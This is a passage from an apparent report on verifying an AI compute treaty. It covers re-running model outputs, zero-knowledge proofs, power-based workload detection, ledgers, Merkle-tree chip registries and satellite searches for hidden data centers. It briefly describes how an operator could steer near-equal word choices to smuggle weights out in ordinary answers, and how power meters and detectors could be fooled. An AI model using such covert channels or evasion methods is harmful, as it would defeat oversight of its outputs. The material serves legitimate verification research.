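Even an honest re-run may not match the original exactly. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them matters. If a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. AI chips add a great many numbers, in an order that depends on the chip model, the software, how many chips share the work, and how many questions they process together. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally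 likely words a model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. In training, the differences build up from step to step.

The verifier could tolerate small differences. DiFR, a method Cankaya cites, feeds the recorded answer back through the declared model and tests statistically whether the operator generated it as claimed. It can reveal whether the operator has rounded the weights. But any tolerance could let the operator steer choices between words the model rates almost equally likely, so that ordinary-looking answers carry hidden data out of the building, such as the weights of a secret model. According to Cankaya, statistical work on this problem has cut the maximum amount that could leak by orders of magnitude.

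Cankaya proposes reproducing every digit instead. The operator would record the chip model, the exact weights, the software, how the chips divided the work and how many questions they processed together. Only the number of questions processed together keeps changing while the model is running. A program can use this record to imitate the original order of the additions, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights, but the program is a proof of concept that isn't built for speed. Another system, Verde, controls the order of the additions, uses more precise numbers, and gets identical results on several kinds of Nvidia chip.

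Cankaya doesn't report how often any of these methods would reject an honest answer, and the approach is very sensitive to that rate. If one honest answer in a thousand failed, 10,000 checks would produce about ten failures at a compliant site. The 3/n rule applies only when there are no failures. With ten, even a verifier that knew the false-alarm rate exactly could rule out only a violating share above 0.07%, instead of 0.03%. It would also have to find out whether any of the ten was a violation rather than a fault, and Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate that.

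### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof would make the sealed environment unnecessary. It lets someone prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the secret numbers used in it. The operator could prove that the model behind its commitment had produced a particular answer, and the verifier could check the proof at home, so no foreign computer would handle the weights. The taps would still have to be in the building, because a proof cannot show whether the log is complete.

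Producing a cryptographic proof takes far more computing than the calculation it verifies. The most capable system for language models in Cankaya's overview is zkLLM, from 2024. On one A100 chip, it took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 word fragments. At half its top speed, the chip could do the calculation in about a third of a second, so the proof took more than 2,000 times as long. ZKML needed about an hour on 128 ordinary processor cores, and a terabyte of memory, for a model with only 81 million weights.

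Even proofs this slow could be useful if the requests to check are chosen at random. At 803 seconds per proof, one chip can produce about 108 a day. Cankaya imagines a company with 200,000 chips that sets aside 100 of them for proofs. Those 100 chips could prove about 11,000 answers a day, enough to rule out violations in more than about 0.03% of requests. Each check covers one request, so the bound applies to the share of requests, not the share of computation.

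Cankaya expects each proof for a model a hundred times larger to take only ten times as much computation, because the computation zkLLM needed rose with roughly the square root of model size. The same assurance would then take a thousand chips. That is a big extrapolation, from 13 billion weights to more than a trillion. If computation rose in proportion to model size, it would take 10,000 chips, or 5% of the company's total.

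These proofs work with whole numbers, whereas AI chips round fractions, so zkLLM proves a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. This hardly affects how well the model predicts text, but the results may not match the recorded ones exactly. Reproducing the chips' rounding inside a proof is an open problem. Standard proof systems also make the operator reveal the model's architecture. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites another objection from 2026, that a "hollow" model can pass such proofs using little compute.

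The systems in Cankaya's overview prove what happened when a model was used, not how it was trained. Shavit judged in 2023 that cryptographic methods were too inefficient for the largest training runs.

### Does the log cover all the work?

Random checks and proofs test only what is in the log. To find out whether something is missing, the verifier needs a separate estimate of how much work the chips did. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the verifier subtracts the work it has checked from what the chips could have done, and sees whether the difference would be enough for a violation. The site with 100,000 chips could do 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in ninety days. If the checked log accounts for 2.5 × 10^26, the remaining 6 × 10^25 is too little for a run of 10^26 FLOP. If it accounts for only 1.5 × 10^26, the remaining 1.6 × 10^26 would be enough, unless the operator can show that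 the chips were idle.

The sum is uncertain because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. An operator might honestly report a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest operator could use the chips for something else and claim that they were repeating calculations. Baker and colleagues list predicting the speed and power use of a given job on given hardware as an unsolved problem.

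Cankaya also suggests checking that the chips have no spare memory for secret work. The verifier would fill a unit's free memory with random numbers and then ask for pieces of them under a tight deadline. If the operator had moved the numbers elsewhere to make room for a hidden model, fetching them back would take longer. Ordinary memory responds in about a tenth of a microsecond and the fastest disks take several microseconds, so the difference is measurable. But filling the memory could take a unit out of service for tens of minutes. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can tell one server's memory from its neighbour's by timing alone.

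#### How much work the electricity allows

Every operation uses energy, and the verifier can put a power meter outside the chip, where the operator's software can't change the reading. But operations don't all use the same amount. On A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation in a 16-bit number format. The amount depended mostly on the numbers involved; multiplying zeros, for example, takes little energy. Secret work in a simpler 8-bit format could take as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation.

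An operator could exploit this range to hide work. Suppose a chip officially runs at 42% of its capacity. The verifier has to allow 2.19 picojoules for each declared operation, because honest work might need that much. If the operator arranges the declared work to need only 1.10, the remaining 1.09 picojoules can power about two secret operations. Over all the declared operations, this adds up to 90% of the chip's capacity. The verifier also has to allow for variation in the chip's idle power, and that allowance could power another 26%. In total, the secret work could reach 116% of the chip's 16-bit capacity, which is possible because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast.

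This is a theoretical worst case. It assumes that every condition favors the operator at once and that the secret work consists of multiplying zeros, which wouldn't train anything. But Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that uses the same energy as honest work and could hide at least 41% of capacity. The limit on hidden capacity falls to 5.9% only in their most restricted case, which adds conditions such as letting the verifier re-run the declared work to see how much power it needs.

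If the same percentages held for 100,000 H100 chips, each with a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second, 41% over ninety days would be 3.2 × 10^26 operations, three times the limit. With 5.9%, an operator could hide at most 4.6 × 10^25, less than half the limit. On these figures, a power meter alone could miss a forbidden run, but combined with re-execution it could rule one out. However, the measurements came from individual chips in a laboratory and relied on the chips' own energy counters, which no treaty verifier would trust.

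#### What the pattern of power use reveals

Changes in power use can also reveal what the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) modelled a data center and found that one meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm. The operator could blur it by varying the work drastically, but in small-scale training, this took 93–267% more computing to reach the same result. On the same number of chips, a ninety-day run would then last between 174 and 330 days. These results come from simulated power readings, so training could be harder to detect in a real building.

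Measuring each chip separately gives more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply to an H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. A program distinguished training from answering queries and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models not used to set it up. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that one kind of disguise lowered detection to between 48% and 88%. A second test, which looked for the moment when training updates the weights, brought detection back to at least 98%.

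Kimpson took the opposite approach and set up a program to recognise the declared work and flag everything else. This suits checking a log, because the verifier wants to know whether the chip did what the log lists. On one H200 chip with a small model of 168 million weights, the program flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches of training, including training under five kinds of disguise. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between answers, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

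At that rate, 40,000 chips with one probe each would produce about 4,500 false alarms an hour. The true rate is very uncertain, because nearly all of those 8.8 hours were idle time and less than half an hour was spent answering. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, and non-AI computing kept the alarm on almost constantly. Kimpson didn't test an operator that adjusts its disguises to the detector, as a government surely would.

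The method's greatest weakness is that the verifier must first record honest work for comparison while the operator controls the chip. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm's threshold, the program completely missed one of the disguised runs. False alarms didn't increase, so the verifier would have had no warning from them. Testing the program with ordinary training wouldn't have exposed the problem, because it still flagged more than 99% of that training. Kimpson therefore wants the verifier to witness the recording, spread it over several days, and keep testing the alarm with training that closely resembles the declared work.

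## What a distributed ledger adds to a log

In the designs for checking logs, an operator keeps the log and gives fingerprints of it to a verifier. This is harder in an agreement with many members, because the operator could give Washington one fingerprint and Beijing another. The verifier could also lose its copy, or alter it and accuse the operator of lying, and other governments would have to decide whom to believe. A distributed ledger would give every party the same record and stop any one of them from altering it alone.

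### How parties build a ledger

The best-known kind of distributed ledger is a blockchain, which groups entries into blocks. Burford (2020), in *The trust machine*, a King's College London report on ledgers in nuclear disarmament, explains how a program makes a new block:

1. It hashes each entry.
2. It combines these hashes into a single hash for the whole group.
3. It adds the time and the hash of the previous block, and hashes everything again.

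Every block includes the previous block's hash, so changing an old entry changes the hashes of all later blocks. Suppose an operator recorded in March that 32,000 chips were being used to train a model, and in June it wants to change the record to show that they were being used to answer questions. It would have to recalculate every block since March, which might take a computer a few seconds. Nobody would know if the operator had the only copy, but another state that had kept a single hash from May could see that the new chain didn't match it.

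The parties also need a way to decide which entries to add. Bitcoin's participants race to solve a puzzle that takes a great deal of computing, and the winner adds the next block. Bitcoin doesn't count votes because anyone can join, so one person could vote under many identities. In an AI treaty, a race like Bitcoin's could give the most influence to whoever had the most computing power.

A permissioned ledger admits only members that an authority has approved. One member proposes an entry, the others check that it follows the agreed rules, and the entry becomes final when enough of them have signed it. Some members may be allowed to read an entry while others see only an encrypted version and its hash, which is enough to notice a change.

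### What a ledger protects

| Protection | What provides it | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change a record unnoticed | Hashes in the hands of other parties | The operator can lie when it makes the entry |
| Everyone sees the same record | A vote on each entry, or a later comparison of hashes | Everyone may see the same false record |
| No single party can delete the record | Complete copies in several places | It covers only what the parties have copied |

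The limit on deletion matters for AI because logs contain trade secrets and possibly military ones, so an operator would probably share only hashes. If it then destroyed a two-terabyte file of model weights, the other parties would have a 32-byte hash showing that the file had existed, but could not restore it. The operator could share encrypted copies and keep the key, but it could destroy the key just as easily. Its rivals would also keep the encrypted secrets permanently, and might one day decrypt them with better computers.

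### False and missing entries

If an entry is false from the start, the ledger preserves the false entry in every member's copy. Before signing, the members can check the format, the signature, and whether the entry contradicts earlier ones (for instance, because the site now reports more chips than it ever received), but they can't check what the chips did.

Burford accepts that a ledger wouldn't settle whether a country's declarations are accurate or complete, and that inspectors would still have to visit. Burford adds that ledgers aren't designed to solve these problems, so judging them by that standard would be wrong. That is fair, but a treaty verifier most needs to establish that declarations are accurate and complete.

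Connecting sensors directly to the ledger removes the person who types in the data, but the data can still be wrong. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that combines AI with blockchains and related tools, discusses oracles, which are programs that fetch outside data for a ledger. An oracle can prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it rained. Similarly, a power meter's signature can show which meter a reading came from, but if the operator has run a second cable around the meter, the ledger will preserve a reading that is too low.

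Lying is harder when two parties with different interests report the same event. If one plant ships a cylinder of uranium and another receives it, a false report from either will conflict with the other's. The same check works for chip sales, which both the seller and the buyer can report, but not for training runs, because the operator is usually the only party that knows what its chips computed.

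Missing entries are worse, because they may leave nothing to compare. If neither the seller nor the buyer reports a shipment of chips, the ledger has no record of it. The same is true of a training run in an undeclared building.

### Trials with nuclear records

Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, had reason to try a ledger for spent nuclear fuel. The country's repository is more than 400 meters underground and should take in fuel for about a hundred years. Inspectors can't recount the fuel once it is there, so confidence in the inventory depends on the records. Inspectors face a similar problem with a finished training run, because the chips are already being used for other work.

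In March 2020, STUK, the Stimson Center (an American think tank) and the University of New South Wales introduced SLAFKA, a prototype with three fictional operators and three fictional regulators. When an operator shipped a batch of nuclear material, SLAFKA marked it as in transit until the recipient accepted it. The recipient couldn't change the recorded weight when accepting the batch, and had to enter any difference as a separate measurement. According to the Stimson Center's *DLT Prototype for Nuclear Materials Control*, facilities could see only material they held or were about to receive. Regulators could follow movements as operators entered them, instead of waiting 30 to 60 days for reports as they do now.

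SLAFKA produced the kinds of reports that regulators require, but it didn't test agreement among several parties. Only the participant that proposed a transaction confirmed that it was valid, partly because nobody had worked out who else should have to approve it. The developers also left security for later.

*Prototype Distributed Ledger Technology of UF6 Cylinder Tracking in Ethereum* (Pattengale and Farley, 2019), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, tested whether a ledger could handle the volume of the uranium trade. The industry uses about 100,000 steel cylinders for uranium hexafluoride, the form of uranium that enrichment plants process, and a missing cylinder may go unnoticed for several weeks. Pattengale and Farley simulated shipments among 11 facilities. Their abstract gives the number of cylinders as 75,000, but the run they describe used 20,000 cylinder numbers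 and 75,000 shipping and receiving events, roughly half a year's worth. They found that the ledger could easily handle 150,000 events a year, or one every three and a half minutes.

The code they published also shows how false entries can get into the ledger. It records whatever facility name and location the sender supplies, without checking that the sender is that facility or that anyone shipped a cylinder before someone reports receiving it. A finished system would need such checks. Pattengale and Farley say the ledger does essentially the same things as a database. They see its main value in making it harder for a facility to hide a missing cylinder by manipulating shared records.

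Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another American government laboratory, tested a ledger for matching reports of shipments with reports of arrivals, which is one of the IAEA's jobs. IAEA software matches 95% of domestic reports but only 25% of reports on transfers between countries, and analysts match the rest by hand. The prototype, described in *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019), gave each possible match a score that started at 1 and fell if the two reports differed in mass or number of items, or if their dates were too far apart. A partial match could help inspectors decide where to look.

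Frazar and colleagues concluded that ordinary software could provide the scores and the faster matching, and that only the tamper-evident record of how the IAEA had reached its matches needed a ledger. They used simulated data and a test environment in which two people couldn't log in to the same ledger from different computers, so they barely tested the ledger as a distributed system. Every state also had to be able to read the others' records, which Frazar and colleagues say wouldn't be feasible under today's safeguards.

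Encryption may not fully solve that problem. The University of New South Wales had also built a prototype for Australia, SLUMBAT, which met the IAEA's reporting standards. According to Burford, its developers warned that members of a global ledger might learn something from the pattern of transactions even if they couldn't read them. The pattern of a data center's entries could reveal training runs, just as daily counts of its busy chips could.

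Burford nevertheless thinks ledgers could help with disarmament, for example by holding declarations in escrow. A state would post an encrypted declaration of its warheads at the start of the process. As relations improved, it would reveal the declaration in stages, and other states could check each part against the original hashes and send inspectors. Burford also imagines location tags that alert every member when a warhead leaves an agreed area.

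An escrow would suit an AI treaty too, because a state might commit to a list of its data centers before it was ready to reveal them. But two states could do this by just exchanging hashes, as long as they added a long random number to each declaration before hashing it. Otherwise, if a declaration contained only a number of warheads, the rival could hash every number up to 10,000 and see which hash matched.

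### Trials with chemicals

The longest trial dealt with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each year, its 193 member states report their trade in certain chemicals that have civilian uses but could also go into weapons. The exporter's figures should match the importer's, but 75% of the reportable transfers in 2023 showed a discrepancy, up from 66% in 2017. *MATCH 2.0*, a Stimson Center report (Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues, 2025), traces many of these discrepancies to honest mistakes, such as misplacing a decimal point or not realising that a flame retardant contained a listed chemical.

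The MATCH prototype lets the exporting and importing companies each enter the same shipment, and flags any difference between their entries before the figures reach a government. A company can add a correction, but its original entry stays visible. The first version, built between 2021 and 2023, had five fictional states and four chemicals. Twelve national authorities, the OPCW and three other organisations spent 362 hours testing the second version, which covered 49 chemicals and still used fictional data.

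A prominent criticism during the project was that MATCH was "balancing the books for the sake of balancing the books". Vestergaard and colleagues agree that MATCH doesn't aim to detect deliberate smuggling. They argue that removing honest errors would make suspicious shipments easier to spot, which is plausible when three-quarters of the transfers don't match. The same argument would apply to chip sales, but not to training runs, because there is no second report to compare.

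None of these nuclear or chemical prototypes appears to have entered regular use. As of May 2025, the next step for MATCH was a possible exercise with three or four national authorities. Some officials told the Stimson team that they might have to change their laws to use outside software, and others feared that governments would gain access to companies' individual transactions. Even the OPCW's own reporting software, which isn't a ledger, had only 39 national authorities as users at the end of 2024, more than four years after the OPCW began to introduce it.

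Pattengale and Farley hoped to connect their system to TradeLens, a shipping ledger from IBM and Maersk whose members carried more than half of the world's ocean container cargo. IBM and Maersk announced in 2022 that they would close TradeLens because they hadn't achieved the industry-wide cooperation it needed.

### A fingerprint of every chip

Ledgers could help track chips under an AI treaty. Cankaya's blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made* proposes that TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, protect its production records with a public fingerprint. Manufacturers commonly burn into each chip a number that identifies its production lot, its silicon wafer and its position on the wafer. An inspector can read this number through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip. Changing it to a different, chosen number would require opening the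 chip and rebuilding tiny circuits. Cankaya infers that TSMC keeps a list of these numbers but hasn't confirmed it.

TSMC would combine the numbers in a Merkle tree, a way of reducing a long list to one hash. With eight chips, it would work like this:

1. TSMC hashes each chip's record, which gives eight hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four.
3. It repeats this to get two hashes, and then one. This last hash, called the root, is all that TSMC publishes.

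TSMC can prove that chip 3 is on the list without revealing the other seven records. It gives the inspector chip 3's record and three hashes: the one for chip 4, the combined one for chips 1 and 2, and the combined one for chips 5 to 8. The inspector hashes chip 3's record, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the published root.

Each doubling of the list adds only one hash to the proof. Doubling a one-chip list 20 times gives 2^20, or 1,048,576, chips, so proving that one chip is on a list of a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. For a billion chips, the proof would be about 960 bytes.

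TSMC would publish a new root whenever it added a batch. If an employee helping smugglers later deleted a thousand chips, the remaining list would no longer produce the published root. The insider threat is real, since Taiwanese authorities detained three people in August 2025, including current and former TSMC employees, for allegedly stealing production secrets. Cankaya argues that TSMC should start soon because a root published before a dispute is more credible than one published during it. The proposal would cost very little and need no treaty.

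TSMC would have to add a secret random number to each record before hashing it. Chip numbers follow a pattern, so somebody who received the hash of chip 4 could otherwise try likely numbers until one matched.

The root can't show that the original list was complete. Cankaya considers a false original record a contrived worry because TSMC would have had to make secret chips before any government had much reason to want them, and without anyone blowing the whistle. That argument would be reasonable for chips made in past years, but it gets weaker as a treaty approaches and governments gain a reason to order unrecorded chips.

 

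The list also leaves out chips from other manufacturers, including Chinese ones, and doesn't show where TSMC's chips went. Suppose TSMC told inspectors that the list contained 10 million chips, and the parties had located 9.6 million. The missing 400,000 would be enough for twelve training runs of 32,000 chips each. Finding them would require sales records, and Cankaya cites a design in which each company in the supply chain signs for the chips it passes on.

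### A ledger of training runs

Researchers have also proposed using ledgers to secure and govern the development of AI models. Allen and colleagues find that the cryptographic tools can make AI results harder to tamper with, but that mainstream AI developers have largely not adopted decentralized governance.

Under a treaty, an operator could post hashes of its code, data and settings before a training run starts, a hash of the weights every day, and a hash of the finished model with the total FLOP. These hashes would need little storage. If a thousand data centers each posted one 32-byte hash a day, a year of hashes would take up about 12 megabytes.

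Every member would receive the hashes on the same day, so nobody could later dispute when the operator made the commitments that Shavit calls for. The verifier would still have to check the work, as with any other log.

### Signed logs without a vote

Most of these benefits don't require the parties to vote on entries. Certificate Transparency, a large system already in use on the internet, works without such votes. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate in which a trusted company confirms that the bank's key is genuine. In 2011, an attacker broke into one such company, DigiNotar, and issued a false certificate for Google. Certificate Transparency makes false certificates easier to discover by putting certificates in public logs, where Google can look for any that it didn't request.

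Each log is a growing Merkle tree, and its operator regularly signs and publishes the root. A short list of hashes can prove that today's tree still contains everything in yesterday's. The log operators don't vote on one another's entries. According to Cankaya, the system has recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013, and Chrome now requires it.

States could copy this arrangement. Each operator would sign the root of its log every day and send it to all the other parties, who would compare the roots they received. If an operator sent Washington and Beijing different roots for the same day, the two signed roots would prove it. A vote could prevent the contradiction, but exposing it afterwards, as signed logs do, is enough for most verification purposes.

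Chrome rejects certificates that aren't in the Certificate Transparency logs, so websites have a strong reason to make sure theirs are there. An AI treaty would lack this advantage, because an unrecorded training run still produces a working model and an unrecorded chip still computes.

A vote is worthwhile when entries can conflict and the parties can't undo the consequences. Suppose a treaty gave each state a yearly allowance of FLOP and let states trade it. A state could sell the same allowance to both Japan and France. If the states relied on signed logs alone, the buyers might find out only after both had trained their models. A vote would prevent this, because the members would accept one sale and reject the other. Entries in ordinary activity logs don't conflict in this way, because each operator reports only its own work.

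Pattengale and Farley apply a checklist from the US standards agency NIST, under which a blockchain may be suitable if many participants exchange things and want to avoid relying on a trusted third party. They conclude that uranium tracking qualifies. But they would have the IAEA control membership because governments regard it as a trusted third party. If governments trust the IAEA that far, it could keep an ordinary log and publish the roots.

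MATCH moved from a blockchain, on which approved members agreed on entries, in its first version to a Merkle tree log from DataTrails, a software company, in its second. Vestergaard and colleagues say the log can process hundreds of transactions per second, while blockchains might process tens. DataTrails worked on the project, so an independent test of these claims would be useful.

### How a state could stop a ledger

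Voting also gives states a new way to obstruct. Suppose nine states run a ledger and an entry needs seven signatures. If three refuse to sign, the other six can't add anything. Many common designs require more than two-thirds of the members to sign, so a third of them can halt new entries.

Requiring fewer signatures would make the ledger harder to halt but easier to falsify. When seven of nine states must sign each entry, any two groups of signers share at least five members, so two contradictory entries can both pass only if at least five states sign both. If five signatures were enough, both entries could pass with only one state signing both.

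| Signatures required, out of nine | States needed to halt the ledger | States that must sign both of two contradictory entries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 7 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |

In a ledger with only two members, such as the United States and China, both would have to sign every entry, so either could stop the other from recording anything. With separate signed logs, China could keep publishing its own roots whatever the United States did.

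A state would have more trouble halting a large public ledger. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, though other blockchains have had repeated outages. The parties could post their daily roots on such a ledger without revealing anything else. Their rivals would then be unable to block the posts, but the ledger couldn't force an unwilling state to post.

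A state can always stop submitting entries. If it reports only when something happens, the other members can't tell whether it has stopped reporting or has nothing to report. A treaty could therefore require every data center to post a signed entry at noon each day, even if nothing has changed. By one o'clock, all the members would see any missing entry, without waiting for an inspectorate to decide whether to report it.

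The schedule would also limit delay, since an operator would have hours rather than weeks to prepare a false account. But a state that wanted to hide a training run would have little reason to skip an entry. It could post one at noon every day that listed the chips as idle, and the other members would have no grounds for rejecting it.

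## Whether undeclared data centers can be found from outside

A data center that never joins a monitoring system has no ledger entries to check, its operator provides no hashes of its logs, and the verifier doesn't know where to send challenges to its chips. Suppose a state declares eight sites, lets the verifier fit them with every device described so far, and secretly builds a ninth. The readings from the eight sites would be the same whether or not the ninth existed, so the verifier can't use them to detect it.

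Undeclared data centers matter little if a state wants to prove its honesty, but they may be the biggest problem if it means to cheat, because better monitoring at declared sites makes a hidden one more attractive. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight sets of proposals and finds that they focus more on keeping monitored chips under control than on finding hidden ones. It also concludes that if dangerous models came to need fewer chips, the search for hidden sites would fail first. Cameras can monitor declared chips however few a dangerous model needs, but a small hidden site looks much like any other building.

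### What satellites can see

The biggest AI sites are hard to miss. OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, will cover more land than 450 soccer fields and need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. Epoch AI also keeps a public database of such sites, which is some of the best open evidence of what outsiders can learn about them.

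Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers recognise AI data centers in satellite images by their cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. To estimate a site's size, they count the cooling units and the fans on each one. A model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products converts these counts into how much heat the equipment can remove, which is close to the computers' electricity use. The researchers then infer the type of chip from the owner and the opening date, and divide the power by what each chip needs to estimate the number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

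The method isn't always this accurate. Depending on how the operator runs it, the same equipment can remove twice as much heat as the model predicts, or half as much. Epoch's analysis suggests its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so a site estimated at 50 MW probably uses between 36 and 70. Mistaking one kind of cooler for another causes larger errors. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of its size.

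On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. This figure doesn't measure how many hidden sites satellites would find, because Epoch often learns of a site from a company, a newspaper or an existing database before looking for it in images. For example, The New York Times alerted Epoch to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi, and researchers then found cleared land and familiar-looking buildings in the right county. A government that controls the press and publishes no building permits could remove many of these leads. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. An intelligence agency with better satellites and its own informants would presumably find more than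 Epoch, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a newer chip may count as several.) The computers would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but they would need cooling towers or large water chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. A site a tenth of that size could use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents would fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

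The 10 MW figure rests on little evidence. In a test, a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it. *How to Catch a GPU* says that this is a single analysis and that someone else might be able to find smaller sites. Some sites above 10 MW may also be hard to recognise. Amazon isn't trying to hide its data centers, but Epoch notes that the company's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside and can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

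Heat images can show whether a finished building is in use. In March 2026, a drone photographed a 50 MW building at the Vineland data center campus with its cooling equipment fully installed. The building had supposedly opened the previous October, but SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* reports that a thermal review showed it was not operating. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so it probably chose one of its better examples.

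A state could also put a data center where cameras can't see it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. Satellite images would probably reveal the construction, especially when combined with purchase records. Once the site was running, its heat would be visible only in very shallow or calm water, although maintenance might reveal it. An underground site would be much easier to maintain, and the builders could pass off the digging as a mine. It might be easier to detect than an underwater site once it was finished, but harder to notice during construction.

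The best time to collect images may therefore be before the treaty exists. A state that signs in 2029 could have dug the cavern in 2027, and a verifier that had kept images from that period could check them for unexplained excavation. Satellites can take these images without the state's permission. Drones and aircraft provide sharper pictures but need access to the country's airspace.

### Ten thousand chips on 15 megawatts

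A state can reach 10^26 FLOP with a smaller data center if it is willing to take longer. Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, used about 300 MW for 200,000 chips in 2025, or 1.5 kW per chip. At that rate, 10,000 similar chips would need about 15 MW. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they perform 4 × 10^18 and reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. The 32,000 chips in the earlier examples would finish in 90 days but need 48 MW.

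Fifteen megawatts would supply about 15,000 American homes but is modest by industrial standards. A large aluminium smelter can use several hundred megawatts. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* quotes an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. This estimate is probably too low because it leaves out many in China.

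Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts that site at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of power for the computers, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia with Huawei's chips has 81,000 on 170 MW. A whole facility typically uses about 1.3 times as much power as its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Applying that factor to these sites gives the following figures for a run of 10^26 FLOP:

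| Efficiency of the hidden site | Power per H100-equivalent | 10,000 H100-equivalents (290 days) | 32,000 H100-equivalents (90 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like Huawei's Horinger site in 2026 | 2.7 kW | 27 MW | 87 MW |
| Like Colossus in 2025 | 1.5 kW | 15 MW | 48 MW |
| Like Google's Omaha site in 2028 (projected) | 0.57 kW | 6 MW | 18 MW |

With chips as efficient as Google expects to have in 2028, the slower run would use less than 10 MW. A Chinese site with Huawei's current chips would be much easier to see than one with smuggled chips of the latest generation. The type of chip also affects the estimate more than errors in the cooling model do. A building that uses 48 MW could hold about 18,000 H100-equivalents if it resembles Horinger, or about 84,000 if it resembles what Omaha is expected to be in 2028.

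A lower compute limit would make the search much harder. MIRI's proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A hundred H100-equivalents could reach that in 290 days on about 150 kW, and millions of ordinary commercial buildings use about that much power.

Electricity records can help a verifier narrow the search. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, whereas a data center's load stays nearly flat. Cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, paper mills and chemical plants also have nearly flat loads, so the records can produce a list of possible sites but can't identify which are used for AI. A meter at the building might pick up the roughly once-a-second rhythm of training, but a utility's hourly figures are too coarse to show it. The verifier would also need the utility to share its records, or would have to steal them. A site with its own power plant might not appear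 in them.

### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. The verifier would add up the chips that factories have made and subtract those in known places to find how many are unaccounted for. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, no state can yet make advanced AI chips in a secret factory, because the factory would be too large and complex. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The verifier could therefore check a factory's chip count against its purchases of memory and machines.

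Using Epoch's data, *How to Catch a GPU* puts world production at 20.2 million chips, apparently counted in H100-equivalents, and reports that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that further research could trace enough of these to leave about a million. A million H100-equivalents would be enough for 31 simultaneous runs of 32,000 each.

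Most of the untraced chips are probably in ordinary company data centers, and even for the traced chips, only the owner is known, not the location. But the number of untraced chips puts a rough upper limit on how many a state could have hidden. If the agreement also tracked every new chip from the factory, the verifier would have to search for old chips only once, when the agreement began.

Small errors matter because the totals are large. A 1% error in a count of 20 million is 200,000, enough for six runs. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so the same percentage error amounts to more computing power every year.

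#### Smuggled chips

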